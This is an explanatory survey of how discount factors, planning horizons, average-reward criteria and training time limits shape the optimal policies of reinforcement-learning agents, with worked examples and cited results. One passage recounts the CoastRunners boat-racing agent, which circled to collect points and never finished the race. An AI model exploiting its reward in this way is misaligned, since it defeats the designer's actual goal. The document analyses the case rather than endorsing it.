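# How discount factors and planning horizons change the long-run behaviour of learned agents

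## Discount factors, horizons and long-run objectives

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. Because rewards arrive over time, the system's designer must decide how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Designers usually do this with a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value and a reward ten steps away for about 35%.

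The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, based on the current state or, more generally, the history so far. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on, which the designer combines into a single number called the return.

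### Four ways to add up rewards

The literature commonly uses four definitions of return, which can rank the same policies differently. As an example, a "steady" policy earns 1 at every step, while a "late" policy earns nothing for 100 steps and then 2 at every step forever. In the table, E stands for the expected value, because chance usually affects the rewards.

| Objective | Formula | Steady | Late |
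|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | E[r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …] | 100 | 73 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | the same | 1,000 | 1,810 |
| Finite-horizon sum, T = 150 | E[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T−1)] | 150 | 100 |
| Finite-horizon sum, T = 1,000 | the same | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Undiscounted total | limit of the finite-horizon sum as T grows | infinite | infinite |
| Average reward | limit of the finite-horizon sum divided by T | 1 | 2 |

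When rewards are bounded, the discounted sum is always finite and cannot exceed the maximum reward divided by 1−γ. The finite-horizon sum is finite without discounting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) counts this as an advantage because it avoids "discounting bias", the systematic tilt towards short-term reward. However, the best action now depends on how much time is left, because fewer decisions remain near the deadline (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which is the right choice only in the final seconds.

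The undiscounted total reward suits tasks that end, such as a game or a delivery. For a process that never ends, the total often diverges and then cannot be used to rank policies. Average reward stays finite but depends only on long-run behaviour, so a policy that wastes its first million steps gets the same average as one that wastes none, provided they perform equally well afterwards. If a task is bound to end and gives no reward after that, every policy has an average reward of zero.

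As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value multiplied by 1−γ approaches its average reward. The late policy in the table has an average reward of 2, and its scaled value is 0.73 at γ = 0.99 and 1.81 at γ = 0.999.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Two conversions turn γ into a length of time. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γᵗ = 1/2 for t gives ln(1/2)/ln γ, about 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. In the example above, the late policy receives twice the reward after a delay of 100 steps, so it overtakes the steady one when the half-life passes 100 steps, at γ ≈ 0.993.

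Rewards beyond either figure still count. At γ = 0.99, those beyond the effective horizon hold about 37% of the total weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total can reach 100, and a bound that Dewanto and Gallagher give implies that one must include 917 steps to guarantee that later rewards add less than 0.01. Small changes in γ also matter more than they appear to. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that moving from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of reward by over 10%.

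Both measures count steps, not seconds. If engineers double a robot's decision rate without changing γ, they halve its half-life in real time; to keep the half-life the same, they must replace γ with its square root. OpenAI (2018) reported half-lives in clock time for OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. The system acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames per second. During training, its developers raised γ from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced the underlying training algorithm was half a second. An average game lasted 45 minutes, or about 20,000 moves, so even with γ at 0.9997, a reward at the end of the game had only about 0.25% of its full weight at the first move.

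### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose that rewards are not discounted, but that after each step the process stops for good with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The agent receives the reward at step t only if the process survives the t steps before it, which has probability γᵗ. The expected total reward is therefore r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …, which is the discounted sum. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace this observation back to work by Derman in 1970. The effective horizon from the last section is then also the mean length of a run, and the half-life is roughly the median.

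The equivalence holds only in expectation, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues note, and single runs vary widely in length. At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of the run length is almost as large as its mean of 100 steps. The equivalence also requires the chance of stopping to be the same in every state, whatever the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may misdescribe a process whose ending depends on the state or on the agent's actions. One example is a robot whose operator may switch it off because of what it is doing. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the constant chance of ending and adds a separate probability of continuing for each state and action.

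### Reasons for discounting

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that is inherent to the problem from discounting that is not. It is inherent when γ describes something about the problem. People may prefer earlier reward, as they do with money, where (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate per step (about 1% at γ = 0.99). Or the process may end at random, because an engine fails or somebody turns the machine off. In such cases the designer wants to maximize the discounted sum, and γ has a correct value to find.

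Otherwise, discounting is an artificial part of the solution method, justified by making the mathematics and the learning easier. It keeps infinite sums finite and makes the basic computation converge. Many algorithms hold an estimate of each state's value and improve it with the Bellman update, which replaces the estimate with the highest available sum of immediate reward and γ times the expected estimate at the next state. The update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating it therefore leads to the same answer from any starting point. The simplest average-reward version of the update has no such guarantee.

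The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks more slowly as γ rises. It halves every 69 rounds of updating at γ = 0.99, but only every 693 rounds at γ = 0.999. A lower γ also reduces the variance of learning estimates, but adds bias. Designers therefore have reasons to keep γ low that are unrelated to how much they care about the future.

In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack". They accept that it might be fine in highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but argue that in robotics it departs dangerously from true costs such as time and energy. They prefer to end each episode at the goal, which keeps the undiscounted sum of costs finite.

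### Can rationality justify a fixed discount factor?

A fixed γ is convenient, but Pitis found that coherent preferences over time do not have to take that form.

His counterexample is an agent that walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path for ever is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Jumping from the middle path to the low path is worth 80 if the agent does it at once and 70 if it takes one more step first. Jumping twice from the high path to the low path is worth 70 at once and 60 after one more step on the high path. None of these values looks irrational. With γ = 0.9, a step along the middle path must yield 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there for ever is worth −20. A step along the high path must yield 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there for ever is worth −30. The model therefore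 ranks the high path below the middle one, which reverses the stated preference. The same arithmetic puts the high path exactly 10 points below the middle one for every γ below 1.

The general argument rests on seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, under which preferences over gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. Pitis applies them to "prospects", each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there. The fifth axiom requires indifference between policies that produce identical behaviour. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires that plans for later be ranked the same just before an action as just after it. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that, as n grows, following a policy for n steps and then switching to another become arbitrarily close in value to never switching.

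Dynamic consistency does most of the work. It means that two utility functions, one from before the action and one from after it, represent the same ranking of plans. Expected utility theory then allows them to differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier. Hence

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(next state, Π)],

where s is the state, a the action and Π the policy followed afterwards. The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ the same for every state and action. It may even exceed 1 in places, provided that discounting wins out in the long run. In the cliff example, discounts of 0.9 for steps on the low path, 0.875 on the middle and 0.5 on the high one, with suitable rewards, reproduce all the stated values. A fixed γ satisfies the axioms, but the axioms do not imply it.

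Pitis offers a partial solution. For any γ below 1, there is a reward function under which the truly optimal policy is also optimal for the discounted sum, with the same value. This has limited use because the formula for that reward contains the optimal utilities, which the designer would have to know already. The match also holds only for optimal behaviour, so the discounted values can still rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order, and learned policies are usually imperfect.

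For long-run objectives, the axiom to question is horizon continuity, because average reward violates it. If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, its average reward is that of the second policy, however large n is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) does without this axiom. It defines one policy as preferred to another if the first is at least as good from some time onwards, and it lets the discount vary between 0 and 1 with each transition. A constant discount below 1 gives the discounted sum, while a discount of 1 throughout gives total or average reward. On this account, the preferences determine which objective applies, so γ cannot be chosen independently of them. The paper treats separately the case in which the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the maximising.

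### When the discount factor is only a convenience

That last case is the usual one in engineering, and the two objectives can have different optimal policies even in a very small problem. Georgiev and colleagues describe a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0, the goal is at 5, and each move costs one more than the number of the position it starts from. Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which costs stop. Pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step for ever, so its total cost is infinite. With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for pushing against the wall and about 11.4 for walking to the goal. The discounted optimum is therefore to stay at 0, even though the goal is five moves away and the effective horizon is ten steps. Walking to the goal becomes the better choice only when γ exceeds about 0.916.

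Dewanto and Gallagher observe that researchers often train an agent on the discounted sum and then judge it by its undiscounted return. When they ran a standard learning algorithm on a small navigation task with a range of discount factors, high values slowed learning and low ones led to policies with a worse average reward. Any MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal at every γ close enough to 1 (a Blackwell-optimal policy), so a safe range exists. Below that range, a higher γ does not always lead to better long-run behaviour. In one small example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), going left at a fork is optimal when γ is very small or very large, and going right is optimal for values in between.

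Suppose a designer wants good behaviour in the long run and has chosen γ so that the algorithm will converge. What does the resulting agent do that an agent with the designer's own objective would not?

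## How a discount factor changes which policy is optimal

An agent that discounts may always reject a better stream of reward because it starts too late. If the delay in the earlier example is d steps, option A, the steady policy, gives 1 per step, and option B gives nothing for d steps and then 2 per step forever. The discounted sum is 1/(1−γ) for A and 2γᵈ/(1−γ) for B, so B has the larger sum only if γᵈ exceeds 1/2.

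| Delay d | B wins if γ exceeds | Value of B at γ = 0.99 (A is worth 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 181 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 0.009 |

With a delay of 100 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes A and gives up half the average reward it could have had. Even if B is still available after a million steps of A, the agent stays with A, because the two sums are the same as they were at the start. But the same agent would go on to B if it began 60 steps from B's first reward, because 0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.55.

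### Raising γ can make behaviour worse

A and B have a single switching point, but the fork described earlier had two. A three-step example shows how that comes about. Stream X pays 4, 0, 10 and stream Y pays 0, 13, 0. The discounted value of X minus that of Y is

4 − 13γ + 10γ² = 10(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8).

X is therefore better when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8, and Y is better in between. At low γ, X is better because its reward of 4 comes immediately. In the middle range, Y's 13 counts for much more, while X's 10, which comes one step later, is still heavily discounted. At high γ, X is better because its total reward is larger, 14 against 13. If both streams repeat every three steps, the switching points stay the same because both sums are multiplied by 1/(1−γ³), and X has the higher average reward. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.7 then moves the agent from the policy with the higher average reward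 to the one with the lower.

By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign, which limits how often the preferred policy can switch as γ rises. The differences between X and Y (+4, −13, +10) change sign twice, so at most two switches are possible. A's reward is higher than B's for d steps and lower ever after, so their differences change sign once and allow at most one switch. The preference can reverse repeatedly only if the stream with the higher reward changes more than once. Dewanto and Gallagher cite an analysis by Jiang and colleagues in which the loss from too low a γ likewise does not shrink steadily as γ rises.

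When policies tie, an algorithm can return one that is optimal only at the discount factor used. Suppose one stream gives rewards of 9, 0, 16 and another gives 0, 24, 0. The first stream's discounted value exceeds the second's by (3 − 4γ)², so the first is better at every γ except 0.75, where the two are equal. An algorithm run at γ = 0.75 may return the second stream, although the first is optimal at every γ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows more generally that, even when γ is high enough that a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal there and at every higher γ, another policy can also be optimal at some such γ without being Blackwell-optimal or having the best average reward.

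### Why the number of switches is finite

In 1966 Smallwood showed that, for a finite MDP, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, with the same policy optimal throughout each one. In an MDP with N states, a policy's values satisfy N linear equations, v = q + γPv, where q lists the expected immediate rewards and P the transition probabilities. Solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, with a denominator that is never zero for γ below 1. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and at every γ at least one of them is optimal. The values of these policies therefore cross at finitely many discount factors, and the ranking cannot change between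 neighbouring crossings. The last interval extends up to 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, call the values of γ where the set of optimal policies changes "irregular points". They also bound how fast the optimal value can change with γ. The optimal value is continuous even at an irregular point, so a switch is hard to notice from the discounted score. With a delay of 100 steps, the value of the better of A and B rises continuously from about 143 at γ = 0.993 to about 149 at γ = 0.9932, while the agent's average reward doubles.

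The argument depends on the values being ratios of polynomials. They may not have this form in a robust MDP, where the designer knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists. Both actions in that example have the best possible average reward, so the long-run average is the same whichever one a given γ favours.

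### Working back from behaviour to γ

Smallwood also found that the policies on either side of a switching point need differ in only one state. (If several states switch at the same γ, one can list them as successive switches with intervals of zero length between them.) If A and B are the two ends of a corridor 100 steps long, with no reward in between, an agent 40 steps from A walks back to A if γ is below 0.966 and on to B if γ is above it. An agent 20 steps from A switches at 0.9885. The position at A switches last, at 0.9931, so an agent that starts there behaves the same way throughout the earlier changes.

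Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi use this property in *What is your discount factor?* to infer an agent's γ from its policy. With 100 states and 10 actions, a direct search would compare the policy with about 10¹⁰⁰ others, but their algorithm compares it only with the 900 that differ from it in a single state. At a switching point the two policies have equal values, so subtracting one set of value equations from the other leaves only the equation for the state where they differ, which is a polynomial equation in γ. The algorithm finds the roots of these equations between 0 and 1, keeps those at which the observed policy is optimal, sorts them, and tests the midpoint of each gap. A final test between the largest root and 1 shows whether the policy is Blackwell-optimal.

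Observing one policy usually narrows γ only to an interval, or to several. An agent that waits for B when the delay is 10 steps but takes A when it is 100 has a γ between 0.933 and 0.9931. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. In simulations, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues changed the rewards and transition probabilities 20 times while the agent kept γ at 0.9, and intersected the resulting intervals. The final range was 0.87 to 0.90 with 20 states and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50. With 10 and with 100 states, both ends of the range were 0.90 to two decimal places. These conditions were favourable because the observer knew the rewards and saw the complete policy, and the agent was exactly optimal. The paper extends the method to policies whose value is within a chosen fraction of the optimum, but its simulations do not test inference from such agents.

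### Long episodes and cheap loops

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that can end and where the designer cares about the undiscounted total reward. They bound how far a policy trained on the discounted sum can fall short of the best total. Two of the bound's three terms vanish as the training error goes to zero. The third is proportional to L(1−γ), where L is the length of the longest possible episode, and does not shrink with further training. At γ = 0.99, L(1−γ) is 5 for episodes of up to 500 steps and 80 for episodes of up to 8,000. If the agent can circle through the same states forever, L is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee at any γ.

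An infinite upper bound does not prove that there is a gap, so the paper also gives an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or move to the second, and either action has a reward of −1. In the second, it can end the episode for a reward of −1 or return to the first for a reward of γ. Going to the second state and ending the episode gives an undiscounted total of −2. Looping between the states loses 1−γ every round, so its undiscounted total falls without limit. But from the first state, looping has a discounted value of −1 and ending the episode has −1−γ, so a discounting agent loops however close γ is to 1.

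Yin and colleagues' conclusion that raising γ can be ineffective when an environment contains loops is too strong for a fixed environment, because the reward in their example rises with γ. If the reward for going back is instead a constant c below 1, leaving becomes the better choice once γ + γ² exceeds 1 + c, which happens at γ ≈ 0.966 for c = 0.9 and at γ ≈ 0.997 for c = 0.99. The less the agent loses per round of the loop, the closer γ must be to 1 before it leaves.

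Yin and colleagues' first remedy keeps γ unchanged and changes the value the algorithm assigns to the end of an episode, which is normally zero. In the loop example, a terminal value of 2/γ makes leaving the loop the best choice for every γ. When every reward is positive, never ending the episode gives the highest total reward, and they prove that a sufficiently negative terminal value makes the discounted optimal policy avoid the end too. When every reward is negative, they prove only that a sufficiently high terminal value keeps the agent from choosing the worst policy.

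Experiments tested this correction with two standard learning algorithms at γ = 0.99. In a ten-state task, ending the episode paid 20 and every other step paid between 0.1 and 0.2. With the terminal value prescribed by the formula, both algorithms learned to keep going to the 500-step limit. With a terminal value of zero, they learned a worse policy. However, the formula requires a penalty of at least 2,178 in this task, where the largest reward is 20. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, zero was already a good setting, and a terminal value just above 100 led one of the algorithms to end its episodes within ten steps. To choose the terminal value, a designer must already know whether the agent should end the episode or continue.

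The second remedy rewrites the rewards in the training data. The method ranks past episodes by total return and reassigns their discounted returns in the same order, so that the episode with the highest total also has the highest discounted return. Among the better episodes, it also makes the discounted return rise by at least a set amount for each unit of total return. It spreads each correction evenly over the episode's rewards. On four simulated control tasks at γ = 0.97, this improved performance in every experiment. On walking and humanoid tasks with episodes of up to 8,000 steps, its final performance was better than that of ordinary training at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. Each result is an average over five runs.

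This is better evidence for practical use than the terminal-value tests, because the tasks are standard and the designer does not need to know whether the agent should finish. But the method ranks single episodes, and in a highly random environment a high total may reflect luck. Yin and colleagues present it as a partial fix and hope for a new objective that rises with the total by construction.

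### A small reward nearby, a large one far away

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, generalises the choice between A and B. In problems that Denis calls "distracting", one place gives a small reward r per step, another D steps away gives a larger reward R, and there is no reward anywhere else. The agent leaves the small reward only if γ exceeds (r/R)^(1/D). The choice between A and B is the case where r/R is 1/2.

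A designer who knows r, R and D can compute a safe γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of the three is not enough, because for any γ the designer picks, some environment that fits the known facts has a threshold above it. This result concerns exact optimality. An upper limit on the distance D is enough to limit the loss, even if the designer knows nothing about the rewards. The agent settles for the small reward only if r/R is at least γᴰ, so it never loses more than a fraction 1 − γᴰ of the achievable average reward. At γ = 0.99, that limit is about 10% for a distance of 10 steps, 63% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,000.

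Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it lies below the threshold for Blackwell optimality, however large it looks. He measures the harm with Blackwell regret, which is the value of a Blackwell-optimal policy minus the value of the learned policy, both evaluated at the training γ or the threshold, whichever is higher. Denis states that a myopic γ always produces positive regret, but his own class of problems contains counterexamples. At the threshold, A and B have the same value, so an agent that starts at A and stays there forever has zero Blackwell regret even though it forgoes half the average reward. The definition usefully separates the γ used for training from the γ used for evaluation, but average reward measures this loss better.

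Even a correct γ may not be enough near the threshold, where A and B have almost the same discounted value. With a delay of 100 steps and γ = 0.9932, just above the threshold, B is worth 148.7 and A 147.1. A learning algorithm whose estimates are off by a little over 1% can still choose A, and this small error in discounted value then halves the long-run reward.

Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm guaranteed, with high probability, to find a policy within a chosen tolerance of the discounted optimum. The test problem's threshold was about 0.84725. With γ set less than 10⁻¹⁰ above it and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs settled on the small reward, after about 26 billion steps each. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five found the large one, after about 100 billion steps. The first setting is too extreme to arise by accident, and the two sets of runs differ in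 both tolerance and γ, so they do not isolate the effect of either. The measured differences in value were about 0.0005 and 0.0025, far below the tolerances, so the guarantee would have allowed the wrong policy in both sets.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained by OpenAI drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. OpenAI attributed this to a faulty reward function, but Denis suggests that it can also be seen as the result of a myopic γ in a distracting problem. That explanation works only if finishing brings more reward in the long run than circling. If circling keeps earning points for as long as the game lasts, a higher γ makes it more attractive, and the reward function is at fault. Denis gives no figures that would settle the question.

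### Maximising average reward directly

For designers who care about the long run, Dewanto and Gallagher argue for maximising average reward directly instead of discounting, especially in recurrent MDPs, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Part of their case is that a safe discount factor is hard to find. The threshold was about 0.83 in the navigation task mentioned earlier, but in other families of small problems it changed with the number of states or with a single constant in the reward function. A discount factor tuned on one version of a task may therefore fail on another, a problem that maximising average reward avoids because it has no discount factor to tune.

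They also point out that when a learning algorithm searches over a restricted family of policies, the discounted objective may favour different policies depending on where episodes usually begin. Average reward avoids this because, in a recurrent MDP, a policy's average reward is the same from every starting state. The undiscounted return by which researchers usually judge a trained agent is also closer to average reward than to a discounted sum.

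Their strongest theoretical claim is that in recurrent MDPs, any policy with the best average reward is also Blackwell-optimal. This holds when only one policy has the best average, but it can fail when several tie. Suppose an agent in one state can either receive a reward of 2 and move to a second state, or receive 1.5 and move there with probability one half, otherwise staying put. The second state gives no reward and always leads back to the first. Both choices average 1 per step and keep visiting both states, but from the first state the first choice has the higher discounted value at every γ below 1, so the second is not Blackwell-optimal.

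Tasks that end pose a more obvious problem, since every policy then has a long-run average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher propose replacing the final state with a reset that sends the agent back to the start, so that one long run contains many episodes. In two small tasks, an average-reward learner trained this way reached the same performance as a learner that maximised total reward, but sooner. They take this as a sign that the conversion is sound, but in general it changes the goal from reward per episode to reward per step. An episode that gives a reward of 15 in 20 steps has a higher total than one that gives 10 in 10 steps, but its average per step is lower (0.71 against 0.91, counting one step for the reset).

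Outside recurrent MDPs, average reward has the opposite fault to discounting, because it is unaffected by any finite delay. To address this, Dewanto and Gallagher treat average reward as the first in a series of criteria, each of which breaks ties left by the one before. The series ends in Blackwell optimality.

Removing γ creates practical difficulties because the algorithm relied on it. The simplest methods assume that every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, and a learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot check this in advance. The basic update may not converge, although subtracting the value of a fixed reference state in each round can fix this. Designers must also reduce the variance of their estimates in other ways, such as shorter training runs, which introduce their own bias.

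It is also unclear whether average reward works better than discounting in practice. Dewanto and Gallagher cite an analysis by Petrik and Scherrer suggesting that when rewards are rare, a γ below the threshold can improve results, because it reduces estimation error by more than it distorts the objective. Yin and colleagues mention an early numerical comparison by Mahadevan in which discounted learning produced the better policies. Dewanto and Gallagher conclude only that average-reward methods are worth using and investigating further.

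## How cutting off the horizon changes behaviour

The effect of counting rewards for only a fixed number of steps depends on where the cut-off lies and whether the agent can see it. A fixed end date, such as the last day of a contract, gets closer as the agent works, and an agent that knows the date can plan around it. A training limit stops each practice run after a set number of steps, but the agent's observations often don't include the step count. With a receding horizon, the agent plans H steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again, so the cut-off moves forward with it.

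### One investment under three cut-offs

Suppose an agent can make one investment at every step. Each investment lowers reward by 1 immediately and raises it by 0.2 on every later step. An agent that counts rewards over H steps, including the current one, values an investment at −1 + 0.2(H−1). This is zero at H = 6, so the agent invests only if H is at least 7.

An agent that plans for a process of exactly 100 steps invests on each of the first 94 and then stops, because an investment in the last six steps could not make a profit before the end. Its total reward is 893. An optimal finite-horizon policy depends on the time left because it comes from backward induction. This method starts at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and works back towards the present, adding one more step of consequences each time.

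With a receding horizon of 5, an investment always appears to lose 0.2, so the agent never invests. It does this although the total return from just one investment would grow without limit. With a receding horizon of 10, the agent invests at every step.

Now suppose the agent trains in episodes of 10 steps and cannot tell from its observations which step it is on, so it must use the same rule at every step. Always investing loses 1 per episode, because the early investments gain 2 and the late ones lose 3, so training favours never investing. If the agent could see the step number, it would invest on the first four steps and gain 2. When it can't, always investing yields a net gain only if episodes last at least 12 steps. An agent that has learned never to invest will follow the same rule after training, even in a process that never ends.

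### When a long plan starts correctly

A finite plan can still begin with actions that are optimal for the infinite horizon, a result known as the turnpike property. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof for finite MDPs with a fixed γ below 1. Let Δ be the smallest loss in infinite-horizon value that any non-optimal action causes. As the plan gets longer, its values approach the infinite-horizon values, because the Bellman update for each added step multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Once every error is below Δ/2, a non-optimal action cannot have the highest value. So in a plan of T steps, all but the last K\* actions are optimal for the infinite horizon, where K\* does not depend on T. The last K\* actions may depend on the time left and any reward attached to the final state.

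In the investment example, an agent that discounts over an infinite horizon invests if γ exceeds 5/6, or about 0.833. An agent that plans only seven steps ahead invests only if γ is about 0.95 or higher. If γ is between these two thresholds, the agent has to plan further ahead before it will invest.

| γ | Shortest plan that starts by investing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 steps |
| 0.9 | 9 steps |
| 0.85 | 15 steps |
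| 0.84 | 19 steps |
| 0.834 | 31 steps |
| 5/6 | none |

The proof's bound on the necessary horizon is conservative. For an agent that can invest only once and has γ = 0.9, it guarantees a correct first action only for horizons of at least 39 steps, although nine steps are enough.

The required length grows without limit as γ falls towards 5/6, where investing and not investing have equal infinite-horizon value. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* proves that such discount factors exist in all but some exceptional finite MDPs. The paper warns that when practitioners use an estimate of γ to decide how far ahead to plan, a small error in the estimate can change the required length enormously. At γ = 5/6 itself, no finite plan includes the investment, even though investing is optimal. The theorem still holds because not investing is also optimal.

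Without discounting, the turnpike property needs further conditions because the Bellman update no longer shrinks errors. Piunovskiy proves that the early decisions of a long plan have the best average reward if, as the plan gets longer, the value of one extra step becomes the same in every state. This happens, for example, when the best average is the same from every starting state and no policy that achieves it moves through the states in a fixed cycle.

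His counterexample is a walk down a line of numbered positions that ends when the position falls below zero. With one choice of his constants, a sure move covers two positions and gives a reward of 2, while a risky move gives 2.2 and covers two or three positions with equal probability. From every odd position, however far from the end, the risky move is the only optimal one, although it earns only 0.88 per position on average and the sure move earns 1. This is because, in moves of two, a walk from position 101 takes as many moves as one from position 100, so the walker can cover one extra position without losing a move. After a three-position move, the walker is on an even number and makes sure moves until the very end. The long-run reward per position is therefore still 1, but the optimal first move depends on whether the starting number is odd, however long the walk is.

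### Reaching or avoiding a state before an unknown deadline

A reachability goal is to maximise the probability of entering a target state, and a safety goal is to avoid a bad state. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) considers a decision maker who knows that the process will last long but not how long. Backward induction finds the best strategy for any one deadline, but in general no strategy is best for all of them. The paper therefore defines one strategy as overtaking another if, for every deadline beyond some point, it is more likely to have reached the target by then. A strategy is overtaking optimal if no other strategy overtakes it.

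In one of their examples, a steady option reaches the target with probability 0.11 at every step, while a front-loaded option has a probability of 0.5 on the first step and 0.1 on each later one. Both eventually reach the target with probability 1. The steady option is overtaking optimal because its chance of continued failure shrinks faster after the first step. But the front-loaded option takes 6 steps on average, against about 9, and if the target gives a reward of 1 per step forever, it has the higher discounted value at every γ. The steady option becomes the more likely to have reached the target only at the 53rd step, when both have succeeded with probability of about 99.8%, and its lead stays below 0.01 percentage points. A designer who cares at all about speed would choose the front-loaded option.

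An overtaking-optimal strategy may not exist. Suppose the agent normally succeeds with probability one half at each step, but may once raise this to three quarters, after which the probability on the next step is zero. Either way, the probability of having succeeded after the two steps is three quarters, so using this option helps only if the deadline falls between them. Any strategy is therefore overtaken by another that shifts some of the probability of using the option to later steps.

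Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove three positive results. First, if each action can lead to at most one state other than the target, some policy with one fixed action per state is not overtaken by any non-randomising strategy. Second, if from every starting state some strategy does at least as well as each rival at all sufficiently long deadlines, and strictly better at infinitely many, then some stationary strategy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, is overtaking optimal. Third, if the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, some policy with one fixed action per state overtakes every other stationary strategy. The same results hold for safety goals, where a lower probability of entering the bad state is better.

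### When a learner mistakes a training limit for a real ending

A learner typically updates its estimate of a state's value towards r + γv, where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and v is the estimated value of the next state. If the task ends there, it updates towards r alone. A common error is to use r alone when the episode stopped only because it reached a training time limit, which makes the learner value the state as if no further reward could have followed.

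Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by using r + γv at training limits and r alone only at real endings. They call the method partial-episode bootstrapping, where "bootstrapping" means learning from one's own estimates. For an investment made on the first step of a five-step episode with γ = 0.9, the rewards inside the episode come to −0.38. The income that continues after the episode, 0.2 per step forever, is worth 2 at the time limit, or 1.18 when discounted over the five steps. Adding 1.18 to −0.38 gives 0.8, the correct infinite-horizon value, so the agent can learn to invest even from episodes too short for any investment to produce a net gain. For this to work, the agent's state must record the income, and the agent must have learned what that income is worth.

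Pardo and colleagues first tested the correction on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and episodes lasted three steps. The standard learner always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not get there in time. The corrected learner headed for the more valuable goal, which is right if the limit exists only in training. A third learner, which received the time left as an input, went to the nearer goal if it was within reach and otherwise stayed put, which is right if the limit is real. The standard learner's behaviour was not optimal in either case, because it averaged conflicting targets for states that looked the same but had different amounts of time left.

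The difference also appeared in simulated robots. With the correction, a one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, agents pushed a cube to a series of targets. Pardo and colleagues trained them for 50 steps at a time, roughly enough to reach one target, then evaluated them over 1,000 steps. The corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one. Each robot comparison used ten random seeds.

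Time limits in training also interfere with experience replay, in which a learner reuses stored transitions. As the agent's behaviour improves, it reaches the time limit in different places, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading. On a grid task with a 200-step limit, the standard learner got much worse as the store grew, but the size of the store made almost no difference to the learner with the correction.

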